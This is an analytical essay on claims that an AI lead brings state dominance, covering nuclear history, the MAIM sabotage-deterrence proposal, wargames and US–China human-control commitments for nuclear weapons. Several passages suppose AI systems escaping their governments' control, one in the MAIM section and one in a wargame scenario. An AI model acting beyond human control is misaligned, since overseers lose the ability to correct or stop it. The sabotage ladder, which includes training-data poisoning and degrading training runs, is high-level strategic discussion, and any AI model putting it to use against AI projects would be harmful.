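The American nuclear monopoly was the only time a single state had a revolutionary weapon that no rival could match. It lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and the United States also had by far the largest economy in the world during those years. If a technological lead lets a state dictate terms to others, there should be evidence of it from this period.

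James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped that the atomic bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, he joked to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that he might pull one out of his hip pocket. Molotov laughed, and the conference broke up without an agreement.

The United States also failed to achieve its larger aims. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work and could punish violators without a Soviet veto. The plan was the closest Washington came to turning its nuclear monopoly into a permanent world arrangement, but Moscow rejected it. Over the next two years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia, where Communists seized power in February 1948. In June 1948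 it blockaded West Berlin.

Truman had good reasons not to threaten more. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. None was assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and neither the American public nor its allies wanted another war.

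The United States may still have gained something from its nuclear monopoly. In August 1945 Truman refused Stalin's request to occupy part of the Japanese island of Hokkaido, and Stalin gave way. During the Berlin blockade Truman sent bombers to Britain, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes supplying the city. The bomb may have encouraged this caution, although the bombers sent at first could not carry nuclear weapons and Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war. American protection also made it easier for Western European governments to join an alliance against Moscow. Marshall Plan aid had a similar effect in Western Europe, but Stalin kept Eastern Europe out of the plan. Washington gained a great deal of influence over the states that wanted its help, but much less over the Soviet Union.

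The lead also ended sooner than expected. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within two months. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had supplied so much information that the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one. The Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, which took longer than stealing the design. A country that stole an AI model would face a similar delay if it lacked chips.

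Someone who believes in AI dominance could object that fifty unassembled bombs are a poor comparison for superintelligence, because AI could spy, persuade, invent and manufacture as well as destroy. Bostrom discusses the nuclear monopoly and argues that an AI with a decisive advantage might be less inclined than a human government to hold back. These differences are real, and the nuclear case cannot prove that an AI leader would fail to dominate. But it does show that a state may decline to use an advantage because the consequences would be too severe, and that a rival may refuse its demands because it expects this restraint.

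The war with Iran is more recent evidence for the same conclusion. Overwhelming military superiority had not let Trump simply dictate a settlement by the November interview. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and AI-assisted bombing killed much of its leadership in 2026, yet he was still discussing how the war would end. According to Freedom Bunker, he described tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz as "babysat by a large US military presence".

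### Leverage without war

The leader in AI might get much of what it wanted without threatening a rival's survival. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable in response to an invasion, but hardly in response to a trade dispute or the loss of an uninhabited reef. With better drones and intelligence, the leader could press a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's objection is weakest here, because nuclear deterrence protects only the interests a state would risk destruction to defend, and Chinese leaders would not take that risk for everything they want.

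The leader could also make other states dependent on its technology. If American AI ran hospitals, banks and power grids in dozens of countries, Washington could threaten to switch it off. The threat would work best against states with no AI industry of their own. China has one and gives many of its models away, so American threats would push customers towards Chinese AI.

AI might also help a state weaken a rival from within. Fearon takes this more seriously than a disarming strike. According to the editors' introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he worries about "mass subversion", campaigns that undermine a society's cohesion, and about more people gaining access to weapons of mass destruction. But he expects individuals and small groups to gain these abilities too, which would spread power instead of concentrating it in the leading state. A government that suspected a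 foreign AI of trying to overthrow it might also treat this as an attack on its survival, in which case nuclear deterrence would apply again.

AGI could make bargaining more effective. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might let governments make commitments they could not later break. A leader could use this to make a threat more credible, or to promise credibly that it would demand nothing more after one concession. The weaker side could likewise commit itself to resisting.

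### Which kind of lead the evidence supports

People who say that the AI leader "wins" may mean any of three outcomes.

| Outcome | What the leader could do | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary superiority | Win some contests until its rivals catch up | A lead of months or a few years in AI that it can put to use quickly |
| Lasting advantage | Stay richer and better armed for decades, and usually get the better of a bargain | Wider adoption of AI, more chips and factories, and rivals that stay behind |
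| Total dominance | Dictate terms to every state, including nuclear powers | All five premises, control of its own AI, and rivals that cannot retaliate |

The evidence supports the view that the leader in AI would have temporary superiority over other states. American companies have a lead, some uses of AI can be deployed quickly, and the war in Iran showed that these uses can matter on a battlefield. Even a temporary lead could decide a short war.

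A lasting advantage is possible, but it is less clear which country would have it. The United States has more of the best chips, and China has more factories. If Ding is right, the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely, which is hard to predict from the present gap between their models. If AI research became ten times faster and the United States kept enough chips from China, a lasting American advantage would become much more likely.

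Little evidence suggests that the leader in AI would totally dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody can rule it out, because nobody knows what superintelligence could do, but no state has yet come close to meeting all the conditions for it. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally are more vulnerable. But the US nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 and the Iran war suggest that a strong state's ability to control even these states is far more limited than its ability to destroy.

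Trump's policy does not fit his slogan very well. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though KJZZ reports that he gave no details. If he were sure of winning everything, he would have little reason to let China help write the rules.

The slogan could still be dangerous if the other side believed it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was a year from being able to dictate terms to them, they might decide to attack its AI projects while they still could.

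## Sabotage and preventive attack to stop a rival's AI

If Chinese leaders attacked American AI projects because they feared American domination later, they would be starting a preventive war, which is fought to stop a rival from becoming too strong to resist, even if the rival has no plans to attack anyone. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes first because an enemy is about to strike.

An American promise not to abuse AI might not prevent an attack, because nothing could hold the United States to that promise once it could dictate terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit to leaving its rivals alone.

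Let *q* be the chance that a rival's project leads to domination if nobody interferes, and *r* the chance that remains after an attack. Let *L* be the loss from domination and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is then better than waiting if

*C* < (*q* − *r*) × *L*

The figures in the table are invented. Each entry is the total expected loss, with domination counted as a loss of 100. Covert sabotage adds a loss of 2 and removes 30 per cent of the danger. A missile strike removes 80 per cent but adds an expected loss of 30, for example because it carries a 30 per cent chance of a war as bad as domination.

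| Chance the rival's project succeeds (*q*) | Wait | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5.5 | 31 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| 70% | 70 | 51 | 44 |

On these figures, an intelligence report that raised leaders' estimate of *q* from 10 to 70 per cent would change the best choice from a cyberattack to a missile strike. The table also overstates the benefits of both kinds of attack, because sabotage often only delays a project. If the rival rebuilt within six months, *r* would rise back towards *q*, and the attacker would have to strike again.

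In the early 1960s American officials considered a preventive attack on China and studied ways to cripple its nuclear programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, so *L* was small. If the winner of the AI race will rule everyone else, as some people believe, *L* is enormous.

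### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A state would have reason to carry out the threat because a rival could dominate it by controlling a superintelligence, or endanger everybody by losing control of one.

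The threats form a ladder, which the paper sets out roughly as follows.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, quietly degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centres or their power plants |
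| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would probably not need the last two steps. Hackers could poison the training data or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. Training runs are unpredictable even without tampering, so the victim might blame the failure on bad luck.

That secrecy helps a saboteur, but it is a problem for deterrence. A government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck does not learn that its rival will stop it. A government may also suspect sabotage when its project fails by chance, and retaliate.

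MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Even a rumour of a buried data centre might alarm a rival, so they suggest formal understandings not to build them, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. That precedent is now discouraging, because the United States left the treaty in 2002 and Golden Dome is supposed to defend the whole country, including its data centres.

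The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, which seems premature. The standoff works, by the paper's own account, only if states recognise that they are in one, and Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" suggests that he expects to be able to finish the race.

### Knowing when to attack

Nuclear deterrence has a great advantage over MAIM because a nuclear explosion leaves unmistakable evidence that satellites and seismometers can detect. A government with secure submarines can wait for that evidence before it retaliates. A state practising MAIM would have to respond to research inside a computer, and act before the research succeeded, since afterwards it might be too late. Such an attack is closer to bombing a country's first nuclear reactor than to deterring it from using a bomb.

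The main objection to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is that nobody would know when a rival's work had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

As with missile warnings, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival carries out 20 large training runs a year, one of which is a bid for dominance. If spies recognise that run 80 per cent of the time but raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the others, about 70 per cent of the attacks they trigger would hit a harmless project.

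Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, since at most of them a spy would need only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with agreed limits, without revealing secrets, though the paper calls this speculative. Better spying would reduce the false alarms but not eliminate them, because stolen messages reveal what researchers believe about their model, and the researchers may be wrong too.

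It is also unclear what stage of AI development should trigger sabotage or an attack. The paper's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, but research seems to be moving in that direction gradually. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research, but a Chinese general would still not know whether to act at 26, 60 or 95 per cent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) similarly warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable.

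Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on the steps of the escalation ladder and to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. But they also concede that defining thresholds is one of the "wicked" problems that no technical fix will settle. Vague thresholds might help deterrence at first, because cautious governments would stay well short of any possible line. They would do less to deter a government that thought it was losing and could not wait.

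A developer could also spread a project over many sites and keep copies of the model elsewhere. If one data centre were destroyed, the developer would lose time and chips but still have the model. The paper responds that the largest projects are concentrated for now, and that inspections could help if development later needs fewer computers or less centralisation. In the meantime, dispersal is a problem for MAIM because an attacker who wants to stop a dispersed project by force has to hit many data centres, which the paper puts on the top step of the ladder, beside broader hostilities.

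The most serious objection to such attacks is that they could escalate. A missile flying from China towards a data centre in Virginia would look much like the start of a nuclear attack until it landed. A strike on a power plant could also cut power to hospitals. The Pentagon plans to run its AI on commercial data centres, so an attack meant to slow AI research might disable part of the American military and look like the start of a war.

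To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyber weapons, so that states have less need for missiles, and data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not hit a city. Remote sites would save lives, but they would also make states more willing to consider an attack. Neither measure would help the victim's government know whether the attacker intends to strike again.

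### What players do in simulations

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that explores when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. The game also explores how players' beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They can help researchers decide what to study next, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

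In another RAND exercise, players were strikingly willing to escalate. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, a new Chinese AI system begins repairing weaknesses in China's networks, and American spies lose access they have had for years. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American banks and factories, but nobody can prove who is behind them.

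Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", though they knew little about what the Chinese system could do or how advanced comparable American models were. They also could not tell whether China had ordered the attacks or had lost control of its AI.

Beliefs about dominance also seem to matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This fits the logic of preventive war, though people who already prefer forceful policies may also be quicker to believe in first-mover advantages.

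Players sometimes stop at spying. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which players act as government leaders and company executives. They often use cyber operations, mostly for espionage. In all these exercises, players risk nothing by being bold, so real leaders would probably hesitate more.

### The "suicide region"

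A state that fears a rival's AI could race harder instead of attacking. The finance researcher David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026) that it might do so even if it expected disaster. The term "suicide region" comes from this paper.

In his model two states can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize, *V*. The AGI is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, whichever of them deployed it. Deployment costs *I*. The expected payoffs are

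First to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

The other state: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

With *V* = 100, π = ½, *I* = 10 and *D* = 300, the state that deploys first expects −110 and the other −150. Both would get 0 if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy first and expect −110 than let the other do so and expect −150. If *D* rises to 3,000, the payoffs become −1,460 and −1,500, and deploying first is still better by 40. The suicide region is the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite an expected loss. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger: it runs from 20 to 320 when *D* is 300, and from 20 to 3,020 when *D* is 3,000.

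Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, under which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. Waiting does not protect a state in the AGI race he describes.

A state has more reason to go first if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. That 10-point difference in catastrophe risk adds 30 to the advantage of going first when *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 300, and 300 when *D* is 3,000. The leaders who most fear a catastrophe could therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

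The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on each state being sure that, if it waits, the other will deploy. If the rival might also hold back for good, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of that exceeds about 27 per cent with *D* at 300, or about 3 per cent with *D* at 3,000. A larger catastrophe then greatly strengthens the case for restraint.

Tan acknowledges that an earlier model, which starts before the race begins, found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighed the advantage of being first. He thinks his model fits the present better because the race is already under way. It is doubtful that China is racing, since its government shows little public sign of it. Tan's model also assumes that the winner takes everything, which is the least certain part of the argument that AGI would bring dominance.

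Other models leave more room for restraint. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a state that expects to be harmed by a catastrophe is partly deterred from causing one, but this fear does not stop a state that cheats only to reach AGI first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

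Tan's model also leaves out sabotage. A state facing a choice between −110 and −150 would accept a loss of 50 to stop its rival's project, if it could count on the sabotage working and then held back itself. With a larger *D*, it would accept a larger loss. The conditions that produce the suicide region are therefore also the ones in which MAIM's threats are most believable.

Better information would not remove the danger entirely. Tan expects that states that could monitor each other would stay calm while AGI was far away. But if monitoring showed that a rival was about to finish, the state behind might rush out an unsafe system or attack. His preferred remedy is for the winner to share the prize. With *D* at 300, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of it to remove the incentive for premature deployment, and it is hard to see who could make a dominant winner hand over that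 much.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to live through the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that the competition is all about expectations of the future, which leaves many opportunities for misunderstanding.

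In the first formula, a resilient industry raises *r* because an attack on it achieves less, and good defences reduce *L* because losing the race matters less. Both make a preventive attack less attractive. If China took similar measures, American leaders would also have less reason to attack.

This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller's approach is better if the main danger is a war started by an exaggerated fear of domination, but MAIM is more useful if the main danger is a government losing control of its AI. A data centre built to survive an enemy's sabotage would also be harder for anyone else to shut down.

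## Agreements on human control, and how they could be checked

The United States can unilaterally make its data centres harder to attack. But it cannot unilaterally stop China from automating the launch of nuclear weapons, or convince China that the United States has not automated its own launches. That would take an agreement, or at least a promise that the other side has some reason to believe.

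### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The table gives the main statements.

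| Source | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | How much of the work AI may do below the political level |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions, including those that end nuclear use | The same |
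| United States and China, Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, advice and carrying out the order |
| US defence authorization act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Warning and advice |
| China, November 2025 | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under control | Anything specific to nuclear weapons |
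| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | What counts as a decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Everything that is not decisive |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | What makes control meaningful |

Only the American defence act is a law, and it states as policy that AI "should not" compromise the principle but creates no penalty. Its phrase "positive human actions" is still useful when read with the Pentagon's distinction between a human in the loop, who must authorise an attack, and a human on the loop, who can only step in to stop one. A launch that went ahead because nobody objected would have a human on the loop but no positive human action, so it would go against the act.

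The other statements are political promises, which a government can reword or drop. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This is almost the same as the Biden administration's promise, but it omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The change may only be an abbreviation, but read literally, the older text requires a person at every critical step, while the newer one might require only one person somewhere in the process.

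The joint Lima statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower than either. If Chinese software judged that an attack was under way, chose the response and sent the order to the missile crews, China would still be keeping to the Lima wording as long as Xi had approved the response before the order went out. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the statement "a valuable first step", which seems about right. China had never before joined the United States in such a promise, but the statement has no definitions and no means of checking compliance.

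A promise about the launch decision also doesn't cover AI outside the nuclear system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a separate source of nuclear risk. If an AI-enabled drone destroyed a Chinese nuclear launcher by mistake, that would not break any of the promises about nuclear decisions.

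The UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 on military AI, and since 2025 it has also voted on AI in nuclear command. These resolutions are recommendations, so even a unanimous vote would not oblige a nuclear-armed state to change anything. In response to the first, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it. Pakistan has used the phrase, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to define it together.

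### What the two governments said in 2026

According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster, but also to keep it controllable and accountable. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and skills in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

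Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. In China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. The two leaders also agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

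Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the plan in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had spoken of incidents involving each side's models. He may have meant companies' models, in which case a military program that entered a Chinese network might not count as an incident.

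Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he calls "SI", for super intelligence. His quotes in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* contain three versions of it:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
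- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would forbid a great deal, including the automatic air defences on warships. The third would forbid so little that a general could approve a campaign in the morning and let software choose every target for the rest of the day. None of the three mentions nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military action.

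The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's own remark, not as something the two leaders agreed, and does not mention military decisions. China may have accepted the American version and chosen not to publish it, or Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement.

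Neither account mentions a written text. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Until one of them does, Lima remains the firmer commitment, though narrower, because China publicly agreed to a specific sentence there. A text could still follow. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

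It is also unclear how the understanding will affect the Pentagon. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that seven weeks earlier Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent leads on relations with China and set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. But he does not run the armed forces, and Hegseth's staff would have to turn the understanding into orders.

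Bessent said that nuclear weapons had also come up in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks that day but set no date for it. None of these accounts says that AI is on its agenda.

### What human control could require

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Irregular Warfare Center notes that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed on what meaningful human control means in practice. Several kinds of rule could define it.

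**Limits on functions.** The simplest rule would list jobs that AI may not do, such as declaring that an attack is under way, selecting a nuclear target or sending a launch order. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak could also be physical, such as a switch that has no network connection and that only a person can turn. This would guard against ordinary mistakes too. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that if the Pentagon integrates its nuclear and conventional systems, misconfigured software meant for conventional operations could cause an accidental nuclear launch.

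**Independent sensors.** At least one warning channel would reach officers without passing through a machine-learning system. They could then compare it with the AI's assessment, as American officers compared separate sources in 1980. However, this channel might miss faint signals that a newer program would catch.

**A minimum time for review.** A rule could give the president at least ten minutes to decide after two sensors have confirmed an attack. If an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, confirmation takes ten and a launch order takes five, the president has 15 minutes to decide, so the rule is easy to keep. If a submarine's missile arrives in 12 minutes, the president has at most seven, even if confirmation is instant. To keep to the rule, the president would then have to wait out the attack and retaliate afterwards. The United States could rely on its own submarines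 to do this, but China would find it harder. Both countries could more easily accept a minimum review time before first use, when no missile is on its way and they would not lose their forces by waiting an hour.

**Testing.** A new AI program would have to pass tests with its intended users before use and again after each update. This conflicts with Hegseth's wish to have commercial models in service within 30 days of release. If testing for nuclear use took six months, nuclear staff would always be using a model at least six months old. That seems a small loss, since reliability matters more than newness in a model that advises the president on nuclear war.

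**Training and a right to reject advice.** A human check can fail because people trust a machine that is nearly always right. Commanders could therefore plant wrong recommendations in drills and count how many the officers reject. If a unit accepted all 20 wrong recommendations planted in a year, the officers in the loop would not be exercising meaningful control. Officers would also need assurance that rejecting the machine's advice in good faith would not damage their careers, even if the advice turned out to be right.

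The last of these rules comes closest to measuring the chance that a person stops a machine's mistake, which is what people want from human control. The other rules improve that chance, but a state could obey them all and still have officers who approve whatever appears on the screen.

### Why software is hard to inspect

A state could adopt all of these rules by itself, but convincing a rival that it had done so is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, inspectors could count and measure missiles. Measuring a program doesn't show what it does, and a technician can replace it in minutes after the inspectors leave.

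An inspection thorough enough to confirm that a warning channel was free of machine learning would also be dangerous for the country being inspected. Chinese inspectors would need to see how American sensors connect to the command posts and how the software processes their data, and that knowledge would help China blind or fool the sensors. China would have more to lose from opening its own system, because its force is smaller and relies more on secrecy.

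Cryptography could help with these checks. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint, and reconstructing the file from the fingerprint is impractical. The United States could give China the fingerprint of a program that had passed agreed tests, and later show that the program in a command post had the same one, without revealing the code. But China would still have to trust that the tests were honest, that the computer it was shown was the one in use, and that no second computer was running in the next room.

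The Lima statement has the same weakness as an earlier US–China promise about what is inside a computer. In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither side could check that the other had complied, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. The promise was a friendly gesture, but no war planner could rely on it.

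Human control may be easier to verify by watching the weapons than by inspecting the software. No program can fire China's warheads while they are in depots, and satellites might detect crews moving them out. An agreement to keep land-based forces at low alert would therefore protect against a faulty program without anyone reading its code. Kimball similarly wants states to move away from plans for a prompt nuclear counterattack. But the United States, which keeps its land-based missiles ready to fire, would have to change far more than China, and China is itself building the means to launch on warning.

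### Declarations, tests, hotlines and bans

Without full inspections, the two governments could still use weaker measures.

| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What each state says AI does in its nuclear system | A state can lie or leave things out |
| Shared tests | How a program behaves in agreed scenarios | The tested program may not be the one in service |
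| Incident hotline | Whether an alarming act was intended | The other side may not answer, or believe the answer |
| Ban on attacking nuclear command networks | A violation, if the victim finds the intruder | It is often unclear who sent the intruder |

Declarations would be the easiest place to start. Kimball wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on their safeguards, with independent audits. Declarations would be useful even if neither side fully believed them. Having to prepare one may show a government that it does not know where AI is used in its own command system. A government that makes a false declaration also risks being exposed by a spy or a defector.

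Shared tests could consist of invented crises and false alarms that each country runs on its own systems in private. The two countries would then compare methods instead of results, as Bessent seems to have in mind for commercial models. This would not detect cheating, but it would reveal few secrets and might prevent accidents, which both countries want to avoid.

The hotline proposal comes from the papers that Jiang and Melanie Sisson published in September. One government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. An older model is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, to which China was not a party. The two countries agreed to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war.

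A phone call is more convincing if it includes something an attacker would not want to give away. Suppose Chinese officials find an American program in a nuclear network and think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect Washington to phone and apologise after 90 per cent of accidents, but also to pretend an attack was an accident, with the same apology, 60 per cent of the time. An apology then lowers the chance they give to an attack only from 50 to 40 per cent. If the Americans also hand over the means to find and remove every copy of the program, which they might do in only 5 per cent of attacks, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

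Chinese officials may not answer the phone in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in the Straits Times, recalls that they refused American calls in February 2023 about a Chinese balloon over the United States. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. A channel that let American officers leave a technical message without requiring a Chinese reply might suit both sides better than a conversation.

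A ban on attacking nuclear command networks would be much easier to check than other limits on software, because each country could watch its own networks without inspecting anything abroad. But the September proposals are narrower than a full ban. Sisson would require a human to initiate any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. A country that finds an intrusion cannot tell whether a person or a program decided to launch it, so it could not check either rule by watching its own networks.

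A ban on all intrusions would be clearer, since any foreign program in the network would break it, but both countries would have to give up more. The United States would have to abandon any plan to disable Chinese missiles through their command system before launch, and both countries would lose a source of intelligence. They would also have to decide which networks the ban protects. An attacker could use a list of protected networks to learn where to look, and a government could be tempted to run conventional operations over a listed network.

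India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since the early 1990s. Kimball says that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the two countries' 2025 war. If so, the agreement did not keep the rest of the nuclear complex safe.

### Would China cheat?

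Sceptics in Washington object that China might sign an agreement and secretly break it, and that the limits might end the United States' lead in AI. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), an opinion article by a former American nuclear war planner, calls arms control without verification "theater". He points out that anyone can copy a model's weights, and rejects a freeze on American frontier models while China keeps building.

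Yet the same author wants to negotiate bans on autonomous systems authorising strategic attacks and on AI-directed strikes against nuclear command and warning systems. He would base treaties on things outsiders can observe, such as computing power and military deployments. He mainly argues against limiting AI research, and the proposals for nuclear command do not require such limits.

Whether cheating matters depends on what the cheat would gain.

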